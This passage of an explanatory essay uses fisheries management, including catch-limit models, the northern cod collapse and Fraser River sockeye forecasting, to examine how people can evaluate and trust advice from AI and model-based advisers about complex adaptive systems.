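# Trusting AI advisers on complex adaptive systems: lessons from fisheries and ecosystem management

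## Why advice about a system that reacts is hard to check

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends actions to a person or an official body, who then decides whether to take them. Some of this advice concerns complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to intervention. A fishery is a standard example. The fish respond to fishing, their predators and prey respond to the fish, and the people who catch them respond to prices, weather and regulations. Fisheries managers have taken advice from mathematical models for decades, and each year they have had to decide how much to defer to it, which means acting on a recommendation without independently working out whether it is right.

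Suppose an AI system recommends that a small fishery catch no more than 125 tonnes next year. The manager adopts the limit, and a year later a survey finds more fish than before. This result does little to help the manager decide whether to trust the system again, and a survey showing fewer fish would have helped about as little.

*Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems* distinguishes systems that adapt as a whole, such as a brain or an immune system, from systems whose members each adapt for themselves. Ecosystems are the second kind, so a fishery as a whole won't necessarily correct a manager's mistake. Levin (1998), in *Ecosystems and the Biosphere as Complex Adaptive Systems*, called it essential to determine how far outside conditions shape an ecosystem and how far it organises itself. A manager faces a small version of this problem when a fish stock changes and either the weather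 or fishing could be the cause. According to *Social-ecological systems as complex adaptive systems*, policies that ignore feedbacks and strategic behaviour can be less effective or even counterproductive.

### How a catch limit works

A stock is a population of fish that managers treat as one unit. It often matches a biological population, though NOAA Fisheries (2023), the US federal fisheries agency, notes that its boundary sometimes follows a political border. Recruitment is the number of young fish that join the stock each year. Recruits and the growth of older fish add weight to the stock, and natural deaths reduce it. When the gains exceed the losses, the difference is the stock's surplus production, and fishers can catch that much without shrinking the stock. *Section 1. (Surplus) production, productivity, trophic level and density dependence*, from the UN's food agency (FAO), states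 that new biomass equals old biomass plus surplus production minus catch, where biomass is the total weight of the fish.

The simplest model of surplus growth is the logistic equation:

surplus growth = r × B × (1 − B/K)

Here B is the biomass, r is the yearly growth rate when fish are scarce, and K is the carrying capacity, the most biomass the habitat can support. The graph of growth against biomass is a parabola, which Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace to a model that Milner Schaefer published in 1954. Growth is zero when there are no fish or the habitat is full, and highest halfway between. Fisheries scientists call that peak the maximum sustainable yield. QuantEcon's introductory economics lecture *Fishery Management* uses r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes, which gives a peak of 125 tonnes a year at a stock of 500 tonnes.

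If the adviser estimates the stock at 500 tonnes when it is really 400, a limit of 125 tonnes looks safe. But the stock grows by only 0.5 × 400 × 0.6 = 120 tonnes, so 395 remain after a year, and a survey is unlikely to detect a loss of 5 tonnes. If the limit stays at 125, the stock falls to 369 tonnes after five years and 312 after ten. The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows less below the halfway point, and in the eighteenth year fewer than 125 tonnes are left to catch.

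Managers get their estimate of B from a stock assessment, which uses a model to estimate a stock's size and how heavily people are fishing it. NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025) explains that assessments use data on abundance (mostly from scientific surveys), biology (growth, reproduction and natural deaths) and catch. NOAA completes about 200 assessments a year for more than 500 managed stocks, so many limits rest on estimates from earlier years. NOAA also describes the models as only approximations of nature.

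The manager then sets a total allowable catch, the legal limit on what fishers may take from the stock in a season. Many fisheries use a harvest control rule, a formula that turns the stock estimate into a catch limit or harvest rate. According to NOAA's glossary of fisheries terms (2006), the actions in such a rule are agreed beforehand. If a rule set the limit at 25% of the estimated stock, the first limit would again be 125 tonnes, since the estimate is 500. But if later assessments overestimate by the same proportion, the limits shrink along with the stock, which settles near 375 tonnes instead of disappearing. The bad estimate does much less damage when the limit is updated with each new estimate.

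Another kind of rule fixes the escapement, the fish that survive the harvest and can reproduce, and lets fishers take the rest. The term applies mainly to salmon management, according to the glossary of the Pacific Fishery Management Council, one of eight regional bodies that draw up US fishing plans.

### Advice that changes what it predicts

A forecast of a large fish stock leads to a high catch limit, which makes the stock smaller. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for any prediction that influences its own target. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020, but in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so undo itself. Predictions can also bring themselves about, as when a video site predicts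 that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently and gets the click. Machine-learning theory usually scores a model by its average error on data from a fixed source, whereas in performative prediction the data depend on which model is in use. A model is "performatively stable" if it fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers. A model is "performatively optimal" if no other model, put into use, would have a lower average error on the data that resulted. A stable model need not be optimal, and data collected while one model is in use generally don't show how another would have performed.

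An adviser's forecast can therefore be accurate even when the advice is bad. In the example, an adviser could recommend a catch limit of 125 tonnes and correctly predict that 395 tonnes would remain, even though the limit was too high. Similarly, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Retraining the model on each new season's data may not solve this problem either. Under certain mathematical conditions, including that the data shift only mildly in response to the model, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, but not necessarily the best one available.

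*Ethical considerations and unanticipated consequences associated with ecological forecasting for marine resources* (Hobday, Hartog and colleagues, 2019) describes a seasonal forecast of where dolphinfish would gather off eastern Australia. Recreational anglers there had no limit on their fishing effort and did not have to report catches. The developers worried that a detailed map would help anglers find the fish and lead to overfishing, so they at first released only a forecast by latitude, even though it was less useful.

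### People adjust to the rules

Catch limits and closures affect fish by changing what people do, and people look for the best option the new rules leave them. *Embracing social-ecological system complexity to promote climate-ready fisheries* (Harvey, Clay and colleagues, 2025) examines four US cases in which managers or planners had responded to climate change or variability: a flounder stock moving north, young sablefish that turned up in other fleets' nets, toxic algae in crab, and plans for wind farms on fishing grounds. The first round of analysis did not produce a complete and lasting solution in any of the four.

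The crab case shows the mechanism most clearly. In spring 2015, the largest toxic algal bloom on record for the US West Coast left domoic acid, a poison, in Dungeness crab. California delayed its 2015/16 season, by up to six months in some areas, and then opened the coast in three stages as crab from each area tested clean. This was a sensible food-safety measure, but large boats that could travel converged on each newly opened area to take advantage of high early-season catch rates. Small boats, which are less mobile and more dependent on the weather, could not follow. Revenue for small vessels fell by 30% that season, while the large roving vessels profited. In 2018 the state amended its "Fair Start" regulations to protect local operations. An adviser that had considered only when the crab were safe to eat could have got every date right and still missed how the large boats would respond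 and how that would affect the small ones.

Not all of the small boats' 30% loss can be attributed to the staggered openings, because the delay itself also cost money. California's landings that season were only 52% of the average for the previous five seasons.

Harvey and colleagues report a second shift of this kind in the Pacific whiting fleet. In 2022 many of its boats left productive grounds to avoid netting young sablefish. On the new grounds they caught unusual amounts of shortspine thornyhead, another species under quota.

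### The catch limit that nobody tried

To know how much of the small boats' loss came from the staggered openings, one would need to see how the same season would have gone with a single opening date for the whole coast, which is impossible. Every catch limit has the same problem. The manager in the example can choose 100 tonnes or 125, but will only see the result of the limit chosen.

A manager sees only one result, and chance can make it misleading. In an ordinary year, a stock of 400 tonnes grows to 420 if 100 tonnes are caught and shrinks to 395 if 125 are caught. Suppose that unusually good recruitment adds 40 tonnes, and unusually poor recruitment removes 40. The survey would then find 435 tonnes after the excessive catch in a good year, but only 380 after the moderate catch in a bad year. A manager who judged advisers by these results would keep the worse one and dismiss the better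 one. Swings like these are common in real stocks. FAO calls the huge variation between year classes (groups of fish born in the same year) one of the biggest obstacles in fisheries modelling. When the QuantEcon lecture adds random shocks to its model fishery, the stock can easily collapse.

More years of data would help, but they arrive slowly. Sablefish typically enter the fishery at age four, so a decision that affects spawning this year will not show up in the catch for about four years. Management adds delays too. When Harvey and colleagues wrote, several years after the young fish had appeared, managers were still evaluating a higher sablefish allowance for the whiting fleet. The sea also changes in the meantime, so the years are not clean repeats of one experiment. FAO considers a constant carrying capacity implausible in a changing environment, so K, the carrying capacity in the logistic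 equation, may change before anyone has estimated it well.

Governments also depart from the advice they get. *Ministers accused of 'choosing' to run down Britain's fish stocks* (Cahill, 2026) covers a report claiming that most UK catch quotas exceed what scientists recommended, and that more than 40% of the country's stocks declined within a decade. If the report is right, those declines are poor evidence against the scientists. Anyone who scores an adviser needs separate records of what it recommended and what people then did.

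Work in mathematics and programming is much easier to check. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof, usually within minutes, and proving a theorem does not change it. A programmer can run new code against a set of tests, go back to the old version if it fails, and try a different fix on exactly the same inputs. An AI system that does well at such tasks has shown that it can reason, but not that it knows how many fish there are or what fishing crews will do when an area opens.

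### Forecasters, fixed rules and language models

How well people can check an adviser depends on what kind it is. A forecaster predicts a quantity, such as next year's recruitment or the size of the stock under a given catch. People can compare its forecasts with later counts and work out its typical error. Somebody still has to decide how many fish to take, weighing this year's fishing income against the later risk to the stock. A forecaster with a small average error may also make its largest errors in the years that matter most.

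A fixed decision rule always returns the same action for the same data, so its designers can test it on thousands of simulated fisheries before anyone uses it on a real one. *A decision-tree framework for the sustainable management of emerging fisheries* (Fiorentino, 2026) presents a recent example for fisheries that are new or have just adopted new gear. Its automated part screens landings records for signs of unsustainable fishing and needs at least six consecutive years of data. With fewer, the framework uses a structured procedure that relies on experts. Fiorentino tested the screening on simulated landings with different amounts of noise, then applied the framework to past data from a Mediterranean scabbardfish fishery, where it would have given an early warning. This result is encouraging, but nobody acted on the warning at the time, so the test cannot show how the fishers would have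 responded.

A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses the text and data it is given to produce an argument for a recommendation. It can use information that no catch formula covers, such as where crab boats are likely to go. It is also the hardest of these advisers to test, because its answer may change with the wording of the question or the version of the model, and a persuasive case for catching 125 tonnes is just as persuasive whether the stock is 400 or 500 tonnes. If the model uses a separate forecast or applies a written rule, people can check that part on its own.

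Language models have already reached fish farming. *AQUA* (2025) presents a language model built for aquaculture, whose intended uses include giving advice and making operational decisions. *Machine Learning in Fish Farming* (2026) describes agents that split a task into smaller goals, search the web and read data from sensors in the water. Other AI systems in fisheries don't give advice. *Casting a wider net* (Allen, 2026) reports on European researchers who combine AI with cameras and traces of DNA in seawater to establish what fishing fleets are catching. Better catch data should improve the assessments, but managers still have to choose a limit.

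There are few long records of language models advising on living systems, but fisheries and wildlife management has many records of advice from forecasters and fixed rules. Some cover failures, such as the stock assessments that missed the collapse of Canada's northern cod. Others cover adaptive management, in which managers design schemes to learn from their own results, as North American agencies have done with mallard duck hunting. Many of these records include the advice, the decision and the later surveys. Scientists also recalculate the size of a stock in past years as new data come in, so they can compare the estimate behind an old recommendation with a better one.

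## Northern cod: a stock assessment that missed a collapse

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where people have fished for them since about 1481. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reports that fishers took an average of about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950, with no obvious decline in the stock. Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University of Newfoundland, led the review panel, which Canada's fisheries minister set up in 1989, shortly after government scientists found that they had been overestimating the stock for years.

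Large trawlers transformed the northern cod fishery because they could reach the offshore banks where cod gather to spawn. The yearly catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and European and Soviet ships took most of it. By 1978 the total catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

### From the 200-mile zone to the moratorium

In 1977 Canada extended its control over fishing to 200 nautical miles from the coast and cut other countries' shares of the cod. The federal Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) planned to rebuild the stock by limiting the catch to about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. This meant a fishing mortality rate, or F, close to 0.2. An F of 0.2 removes about 18% of the fish in a year (1 − e^−0.2) if nothing else kills them. At the target rate, one more unit of fishing effort adds only a tenth as much to the catch as the first unit of effort on an unfished stock.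 DFO meant the target to be cautious, since an F of about 0.4 would have given the largest catch from each generation of young fish.

For some years the plan seemed to work. The total allowable catch rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984 and stayed there through 1988. The 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four or older and F at 0.21, almost exactly on target. By 1990 the department's scientists had cut that estimate of the stock by about 40%, to roughly 900,000 tonnes. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, explains what went wrong. Baird and Bishop had also written the 1987 assessment.

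An assessment in autumn 1988 suggested that the stock was much smaller than previously thought, and a second in early 1989 confirmed it. Fishing at the target rate now meant a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set the limit at 235,000. A year later, the Harris panel concluded that fishing mortality (F) was at least 0.45, which removes about 36% of the fish in a year. It urged the government to reduce F to 0.30 immediately and to 0.20 as soon as possible. The government accepted all but two of the panel's 29 recommendations, according to the *Report of the Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod* (Dunne, 1990).

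Even the critics underestimated the danger. Harris warned of a serious decline but saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. *Northern Cod*, a summary written by the ocean research programme U.S. GLOBEC before the fishery closed, called the public's belief in a collapse "erroneous". New methods had lowered the estimates for every past year as well, so it attributed the drop in the estimate to the change in methods rather than a decline in the stock. This was a fair point about the trend, but if there had always been fewer cod than previously estimated, the same catches had always taken a larger share of them. U.S. GLOBEC nevertheless expected the stock to grow further if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

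On 2 July 1992 the minister closed the northern cod fishery. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, recalls that the stock had shrunk by as much as 95% since the early 1960s and that 30,000 to 40,000 people, about a tenth of the working population, lost their jobs. The minister's press release included a graph forecasting that the spawning stock would grow about tenfold by 1994, a recovery that did not happen. No independent scientists had reviewed the forecast. When officials met to discuss it, their colleagues criticised it heavily, but they were told that it was too late to change the graph, which was already in the minister's briefing material.

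### Two measures that disagreed

Scientists estimated the original size of each year class by adding up the fish caught from it at every age and allowing for natural deaths. This method gives good estimates for fish that have already passed through the fishery, provided the catch records are complete. The cod records weren't, because crews threw some fish back dead and under-reported others. For fish that are still alive, the method also needs the fishing rate, the share of the stock that is caught, as an input. The Harris panel gave the example of a catch of 150,000 tonnes. If that is 15% of the stock, there are 1,000,000 tonnes of fish, and if it is 25%, there are 600,000.

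To choose the rate, the scientists compared their reconstruction with two outside measures of abundance. One was the catch rate of commercial trawlers, the weight of fish caught for a given amount of fishing. The other was a research survey by government ships, which towed a net through the area each autumn. The survey always implied a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The scientists usually settled on a figure midway between the two, although Baird and colleagues admit they had no justification for any particular weighting.

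The 1986 survey found far more cod than the surveys of 1984 and 1985. The stock could not have grown that fast, so at least one of the results had to be wrong. The scientists doubted the two low years because the water near the bottom had been the coldest since the surveys began, which might have kept cod out of the nets. The survey had also found fewer flatfish, even though they were little fished. These doubts made the high 1986 figure look believable, and it strongly influenced the 1987 assessment. Later analysis showed that the 1984 and 1985 surveys had been too low, but also that the 1986 survey was far too high, which Harris attributes mainly to a change in the survey's timing. The scientists had looked harder for faults in the unwelcome low results than in the welcome high one.

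Good luck also hid the error. Several strong year classes joined the stock in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so it kept growing until 1984 even though crews were catching fish at about twice the planned rate. Anyone who judged the advice by the stock's growth would have approved of it for seven years.

### How a planned 20% became 33%

Retrospective error occurs when scientists, as new data arrive, keep revising past stock estimates in the same direction. If scientists estimate a stock at 1,000,000 tonnes, managers who want to harvest 20% of it will allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes. If later data show that there were only 600,000 tonnes, the fleet took 33% of the stock. The 1987 cod assessment overestimated the stock by the same proportion. Because the catch limit stayed at 266,000 tonnes for five years, the true harvest rate also rose whenever the stock shrank.

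Scientists can look for this problem before a stock collapses. They run the assessment with all the data, then delete the latest year and run it again, then delete another year, and so on. Each shortened run shows what the same model would have estimated at the time. The usual summary is Mohn's rho, named after the Canadian fisheries scientist Robert Mohn:

rho = average of (E − R) / R

Here E is a shortened run's estimate of stock size in its final year, and R is the full run's estimate for that year. For example, if the full run gives 600,000 tonnes in each of three years and the shortened runs gave 1,000,000, 900,000 and 720,000 tonnes, the errors are +67%, +50% and +20%, so rho is about 0.46. A positive rho for stock size means that the model has tended to overestimate it, and a negative rho means that the model has tended to underestimate it.

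A rho near zero shows only that the runs agree with each other, and they could all share one wrong assumption, for instance about how many cod die of natural causes. Rho also tests only the current model. In 1989 the department changed both its data and its method, so rerunning the old model on shorter records would have captured only part of that revision.

### Why catch rates can stay high

Commercial catch rates are cheap and plentiful, but crews don't sample the sea at random. They go where the fish are. Cod crowd together to spawn, and if a shrinking stock keeps forming dense crowds, a trawler that finds one can still fill its net. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability, and they often describe it with a power curve:

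catch rate = c × (abundance)^0.3

The constant c depends on the units. If abundance falls by 80%, the catch rate falls by only 38%, to 0.2^0.3 = 0.62 of its old level. If the stock halves, the catch rate falls by about 19%, which a manager could easily mistake for a poor season.

The exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration and may not be what misled the cod assessors. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* tests several possible relationships between catch rates and cod numbers, and re-estimates the past stock from survey data alone. It finds that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed shape of the relationship contributed significantly to the collapse.

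There is better evidence for a simpler fault, which is that the assessors didn't allow enough for trawler crews getting better at fishing. From 1978 the catch-rate series relied on Canadian boats, whose crews were still learning the offshore grounds and acquiring new equipment. Their catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and the assessors took too much of this as growth in the stock. The Harris panel checked by estimating fishing mortality (F) in 1988 from commercial data alone, dropping the early years one at a time. Including the early years had made fishing look lighter than it was. F came out at 0.34 with all the data from 1978 onwards, 0.48 starting from 1982, and 0.57 starting from 1985, though the last two or three years alone gave about 0.45.

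### What the inshore fishers saw

Inshore fishers work from smaller boats with traps, nets and lines, and traditionally they waited for the cod to migrate to the coast in summer. When the Harris panel held public hearings in 1989, many of them said that the large schools no longer came. They had bought more gear and worked harder, but their landings kept falling, and they blamed the trawlers that fished the spawning grounds. They had been saying this for years. Some outside scientists also disagreed with the department. In 1986 Keats, Steele and Green, biologists at Memorial University, wrote a review of the evidence on behalf of an association of inshore fishers and argued that the department was overestimating the stock.

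The assessment had no way to use the fishers' evidence, because both of its measures came from offshore and nobody had built an inshore catch-rate series. A bad inshore season could also be explained without a decline in the stock, since changes in the sea had always disrupted the cod's migration and ruined the local fishery, sometimes for several years running. Inshore crews were taking a larger share of the total catch than in the 1960s, which made their complaint harder to interpret. They were also competing with the trawlers for quota, so they had a stake in the assessment's result. A task group that examined the problem in 1987 said the department's scientists understood their models well, but it wanted them to work more closely with oceanographers and specialists in fish behaviour.

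Harris adds another reason, a "strong emotional and intellectual commitment" to the belief that the plan was working. Without it, the panel thought, the department might have treated the fishers' growing scepticism as a warning and re-examined the known weak points of the assessment. The panel recommended an inshore catch-rate series as an additional check, but did not propose replacing the models with the fishers' word. Its own estimate of fishing mortality (F) from inshore data was 0.50, even higher than the department's revised figure of 0.44.

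### Overfishing and the environment

When the minister closed the fishery, the department attributed the collapse mainly to ecological factors. Its scientific committee pointed to extreme cold and ice in 1991 but conceded that nobody had quantified their effect. Hutchings, who joined the department as a temporary researcher four months after the closure, found the argument weak. The sea surface off St. John's was unusually cold in 1991, but the water from 50 metres down to near the bottom was not. Cod had also lived through longer cold periods in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries without much effect on catches.

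Comparisons with other stocks support overfishing as the cause of the collapse. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined 20 cod stocks and found very high fishing mortality in the years before they collapsed, but no matching failure in the survival of young fish. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?* they studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They detected no drop in recruitment among the year classes that mattered most, although their test would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. An individual stock could still have had poor recruitment, and Baird and colleagues estimated that the northern cod born in 1983 and 1984 were among the weakest year classes in 28 years.

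Many of the department's assessment scientists thought that something other than fishing had suddenly begun to kill more cod. Myers and Cadigan (1994) point out in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* that this conclusion depended on assuming that the survey's errors for different ages of fish were independent. The 1986 survey casts doubt on that assumption because it overestimated every age group.

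The environmental explanation has become stronger since then, but it now points to hunger more than cold. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in the early 1990s. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) uses the body condition of cod to track deaths from starvation, and its index for older cod rose to about five times the 1989 level within a few years. Lack of food also helps explain why the stock took so long to recover. Fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004, while natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995, more than twice the 0.2 that the Harris panel used.

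Overfishing and environmental change probably both contributed to the collapse. Fishing at twice the intended rate had already depleted the stock before the capelin disappeared, and a small stock is more vulnerable to hunger or cold. Much of the case for overfishing comes from a few researchers who often worked together, but the department's revised estimates also show fishing mortality far above the target in the 1980s.

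### A lower threshold and a reopened fishery

Canadian managers compare the weight of spawning cod with a limit reference point. Below it, the stock is in the "critical zone", where the risk of serious harm is high. Until 2023 the limit for northern cod was the average spawning stock of the 1980s. That year scientists extended their model back to 1954, added data on capelin and young cod, and adopted a new limit based on the stock size that would give the maximum sustainable yield. Regular and colleagues put the new limit roughly 40% below the old one. The stock of 2021 had stood at 52% of the old limit, and it now stood at 116% of the new one. Both models put it at about 400,000 tonnes. (A 40% cut would by itself have turned 52% into about 87%, so either these figures are loosely rounded or the new model also found somewhat more fish.)

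The change may well have been justified, since the 1980s average came from a shorter record. But the cod had left the critical zone without becoming noticeably more numerous. In the March 2024 assessment, the stock had less than a 50% chance of growing by 2027 at every catch level examined. The chance of falling back into the critical zone was 42% with no fishing and 52% with double the existing catch of about 13,500 tonnes.

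The government ended the moratorium that June and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes. According to Canadian press reports, the department's officials had recommended keeping the moratorium. The limit rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*.

So far the assessments have moved in the government's favour. The spawning stock was estimated at 1.2 times the limit reference point in 2024, 2.0 times in DFO's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) and 2.3 times in the March 2026 assessment. The 2026 assessment also gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the "healthy zone", the highest of DFO's three categories (DFO 2026). Cod take years to mature, so the jump from 1.2 to 2.0 in one year probably reflects, in large part, a revised estimate rather than growth. The direction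 of the error has also changed. Retrospective analysis in 2025 showed that the model was underestimating the spawning stock.

*Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, by the conservation group Oceana Canada, attributes the new status largely to the changed reference points and an upward adjustment of the estimates. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), disagrees and says its members had reported strong signs of rebuilding for years. This time the assessment matches their reports. But fishers also gain from a higher catch limit, so their reports need the same independent check that the inshore fishers' warnings needed in the 1980s.

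VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reports that the union's president calls the increase sustainable because it keeps the harvest rate at 12%. If the stock were overestimated as badly as in 1987, a planned 12% would actually be 20%. Managers aimed for about that rate in the 1980s, so the present limit leaves much more room for error than the old one did. A 20% harvest would still be heavy if capelin became scarce again and natural deaths rose.

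### Revisions in other fisheries

Assessments of other fisheries have also overstated the amount of fish. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) compared older and newer assessments of 230 fisheries. The older assessments had generally overstated the amount of fish in overfished stocks, stocks of low commercial value and stocks in warming regions. Reported recoveries of overfished stocks were often inaccurate as well. After adjusting for the bias, Edgar and colleagues concluded that 85% more stocks than officially recognised had probably fallen below a tenth of their largest recorded size.

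In a commentary in the same issue, Rainer Froese and Daniel Pauly accepted that the models were too optimistic and called for simpler ones and for more caution when the size of a stock is in doubt. However, the comparison, like Mohn's rho, treats the newest assessment as correct, though that assessment may also be revised. The 85% figure is more doubtful than the finding about overfished stocks, because it depends on today's estimates having the same bias as earlier ones, and the recent northern cod model has erred in the opposite direction. The finding about overfished stocks rests on revisions that scientists have already made, and it is more worrying for managers because a depleted stock is least able to withstand a catch limit that is too high.

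## Fraser River sockeye: forecasts that miss and counts that correct them

DFO took about two years to discover that its 1987 estimate of northern cod was far too high. The department also forecasts how many sockeye salmon will return to British Columbia's Fraser River each summer. Errors in that forecast become clear within weeks, because people count the fish as they arrive.

Most Fraser sockeye live four years. They hatch in a stream, grow for a year in a lake, and go to sea for two or three years before returning to the same stream to spawn and die. The salmon that returned in 2025 were therefore mainly the offspring of fish that spawned in 2021. In several stocks, one year in every four has a much larger run than the other three, so forecasters often look back four years rather than one. The largest return on record was 28.25 million fish in 2010, and the smallest was 288,000 in 2020.

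### How the department makes its forecast

Dionne, Gao and Lilly (2025), in *Pre-season Run Size Forecasts for Fraser River Sockeye (Oncorhynchus nerka)*, describe 27 separate forecasts, one for each of 19 major and 8 minor stocks. The main input is the number of females that spawned successfully four years earlier. The simplest models multiply that number by a recent survival rate, or just repeat an earlier return. Others assume a curve, such as the Ricker model:

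returning adults = a × S × e^(−bS)

Here S is the number of spawners, a is the number of returning offspring per spawner when spawners are scarce, and b sets how strongly crowding reduces survival. The Larkin model extends this curve to include crowding from the spawners of the previous three years. Some versions of the curve add sea surface temperature, river flow, or the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow alternation of warm and cool water in the North Pacific. In 2025 only six of the 27 forecasts used an environmental variable. For 12 stocks, the department predicted the number of five-year-old fish from the number of their siblings that had returned at age four the year before. Other researchers have forecast some of the same salmon without assuming any equation.

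The department's scientists test how well each model would have forecast past returns, then choose one for each major stock by consensus. The biological models are Bayesian, meaning they treat survival and the other unknowns as ranges of more and less likely values. The published forecast is therefore a set of run sizes, each with a probability.

The Early Stuart stock, the first to arrive each summer, is a simple example. About 26,000 females spawned successfully in 2021. The median forecast for 2025 was 116,000 fish, or 4.5 returning adults per female. The department put the chance of fewer than 42,000 fish (1.6 per female) at 10%, and the chance of more than 319,000 (12.3 per female) at 10%. About 736,000 came back, or 28 per female, which is higher than the stock's best four-year average since 1948. The department had a reasonable count of the parents but could not predict how many of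 their young would survive.

### Intervals that are usually right and not very useful

The table compares the forecast and the return for the whole river in each of four years, in millions of fish. The 2025 return comes from the Pacific Salmon Commission's *No. 10 Weekly Report* (2025), and the 2026 return comes from its *Run Status and Escapement* (2026). The 2026 forecast comes from *Pre-season run size forecasts for Fraser River sockeye salmon (Onchorhynchus nerka)* (Dionne and Lilly, 2026).

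| Year | Median forecast | 80% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.578 | 3.556 to 37.617 | 1.590 |
| 2010 | 13.989 | 5.360 to 40.924 | 28.250 |
| 2025 | 2.947 | 0.736 to 13.140 | 8.793 (counted or caught by 11 September) |
| 2026 | 7.743 | 1.953 to 30.600 | 3.016 (official estimate on 2 October) |

The 2026 return is still an estimate. It stood at 2.796 million on 25 August and rose later. Staff had counted or recorded as catch only 2.08 million fish, but the sonar count in that total was the same as on 28 August, so the total probably left out later arrivals. Both figures fall inside the forecast interval.

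The median forecasts were a poor guide even to the direction of change. Between 2009 and 2010 the median forecast rose by about a third, while the return grew almost eighteenfold. Between 2025 and 2026 the median more than doubled, but the return fell by about two thirds.

The intervals did much better. A forecaster is well calibrated if 80% of outcomes fall inside its 80% intervals, and the return fell inside the interval in 23 of the 27 years from 1998 to 2024, or 85%. It did so again in 2025 and 2026. But the top of the interval was 18 times the bottom in 2025 and 16 times the bottom in 2026. Managers would allow almost no fishing at the low end of such a range and could allow a catch of millions at the high end.

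Good coverage is also easy to achieve. Someone who had predicted "between 0.5 and 16 million" every year would have been right in 23 of the same 27 years, and again in 2025 and 2026. Choosing that range requires hindsight, and its top is 32 times its bottom. The top of the department's interval was never more than about 18 times the bottom, so its forecasts did contain some information in that relative sense. Still, an adviser can have an excellent calibration record and tell the manager very little.

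The coverage rate also didn't show that the forecasts tended to be too high. In all four misses before 2025, the return fell below the interval, and from 2005 to 2020 it was lower than the median forecast in 14 of 16 years. In 2022 the department began choosing models by how well they would have forecast returns in recent years, when fewer young salmon were surviving. The 2023 forecast was the most accurate on record, but the 2025 run was three times the median forecast, and the 2026 run was less than half the median forecast for that year.

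### Counting the run as it arrives

The forecast is used mainly to plan the season. Once the fish appear, the Pacific Salmon Commission, which Canada and the United States set up to manage the salmon they share, takes over estimating their number. Its Fraser River Panel, with members from both countries, meets about twice a week in summer and decides when commercial boats may fish in the waters it controls.

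The first evidence comes from test fishing. Sockeye reach the river around either end of Vancouver Island, through Johnstone Strait in the north or Juan de Fuca Strait in the south. Hired boats make test catches in the river and on both routes, because the share of fish taking each route changes. In 2026 the Pacific Salmon Commission expected 67% to take the northern route. The five-day average was 79% at the end of July and 97% in late August, yet the commission's average for the season up to 28 August was only 36%. Single catches are also erratic. One test boat in the north caught 1,460 sockeye on 10 August and 83 two days later.

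Geneticists then use DNA, usually from samples of up to about 100 fish, to work out which stocks the fish belong to. The panel needs to know this because it manages the sockeye in four groups, named after the time they migrate: Early Stuart, Early Summer, Summer and Late. One sample from late July was 15% Early Summer, 58% Summer and 27% Late.

About six days after passing through Juan de Fuca Strait, the fish reach Mission, a town on the lower Fraser, where sonar counts them. Staff divide the count among the groups and add the catch from downstream. To estimate the final run, they must also allow for fish that have not arrived yet. The pre-season forecast is their starting estimate, called a prior in Bayesian statistics, and it matters less as the counts accumulate. The panel usually waits until the peak of a group has passed the test boats at sea before it adopts a new run size, because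 until then a small run looks much like a late one.

The adopted run size determines how much fishing the panel can allow. From it, managers subtract the spawners they want, an extra allowance for fish dying on the way upstream, and the test catch. For the Early Summer group in 2026, the forecast of 1,164,000 fish implied an available harvest of 573,000. A run of 540,000 implied 142,000, and a run of 200,000 implied none, although fisheries for other groups could take up to 40,000 Early Summer fish incidentally.

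Sonar counts can also be wrong. By 28 August, a second sonar station at Qualark, farther up the river, had counted 22% fewer fish than expected from the Mission count, a gap of about 338,000. People had caught only about 75,000 sockeye upstream of Mission, so fishing cannot explain most of the gap. Some fish may have died in the unusually warm water, or one of the counts may have been wrong.

The counts correct the forecast over several revisions. The panel put the Summer group at 2.4 million on 11 August and 2.2 million on 14 August. By 25 August it had cut the estimate to 1.5 million, according to the Pacific Salmon Commission's *Draft Agenda PSC Fraser River Panel Meeting* (2026), and by October it had raised the estimate to 1.75 million. Later counts could stop further fishing but could not restore fish already caught. When the staff's table showed no surplus in any of the four groups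 on 28 August, people had already caught about 272,000 Fraser sockeye, nearly 10% of the estimated run. First Nations fisheries for food, social and ceremonial purposes took most of these, and US fishers took about 32,000.

### The panel overrides its staff

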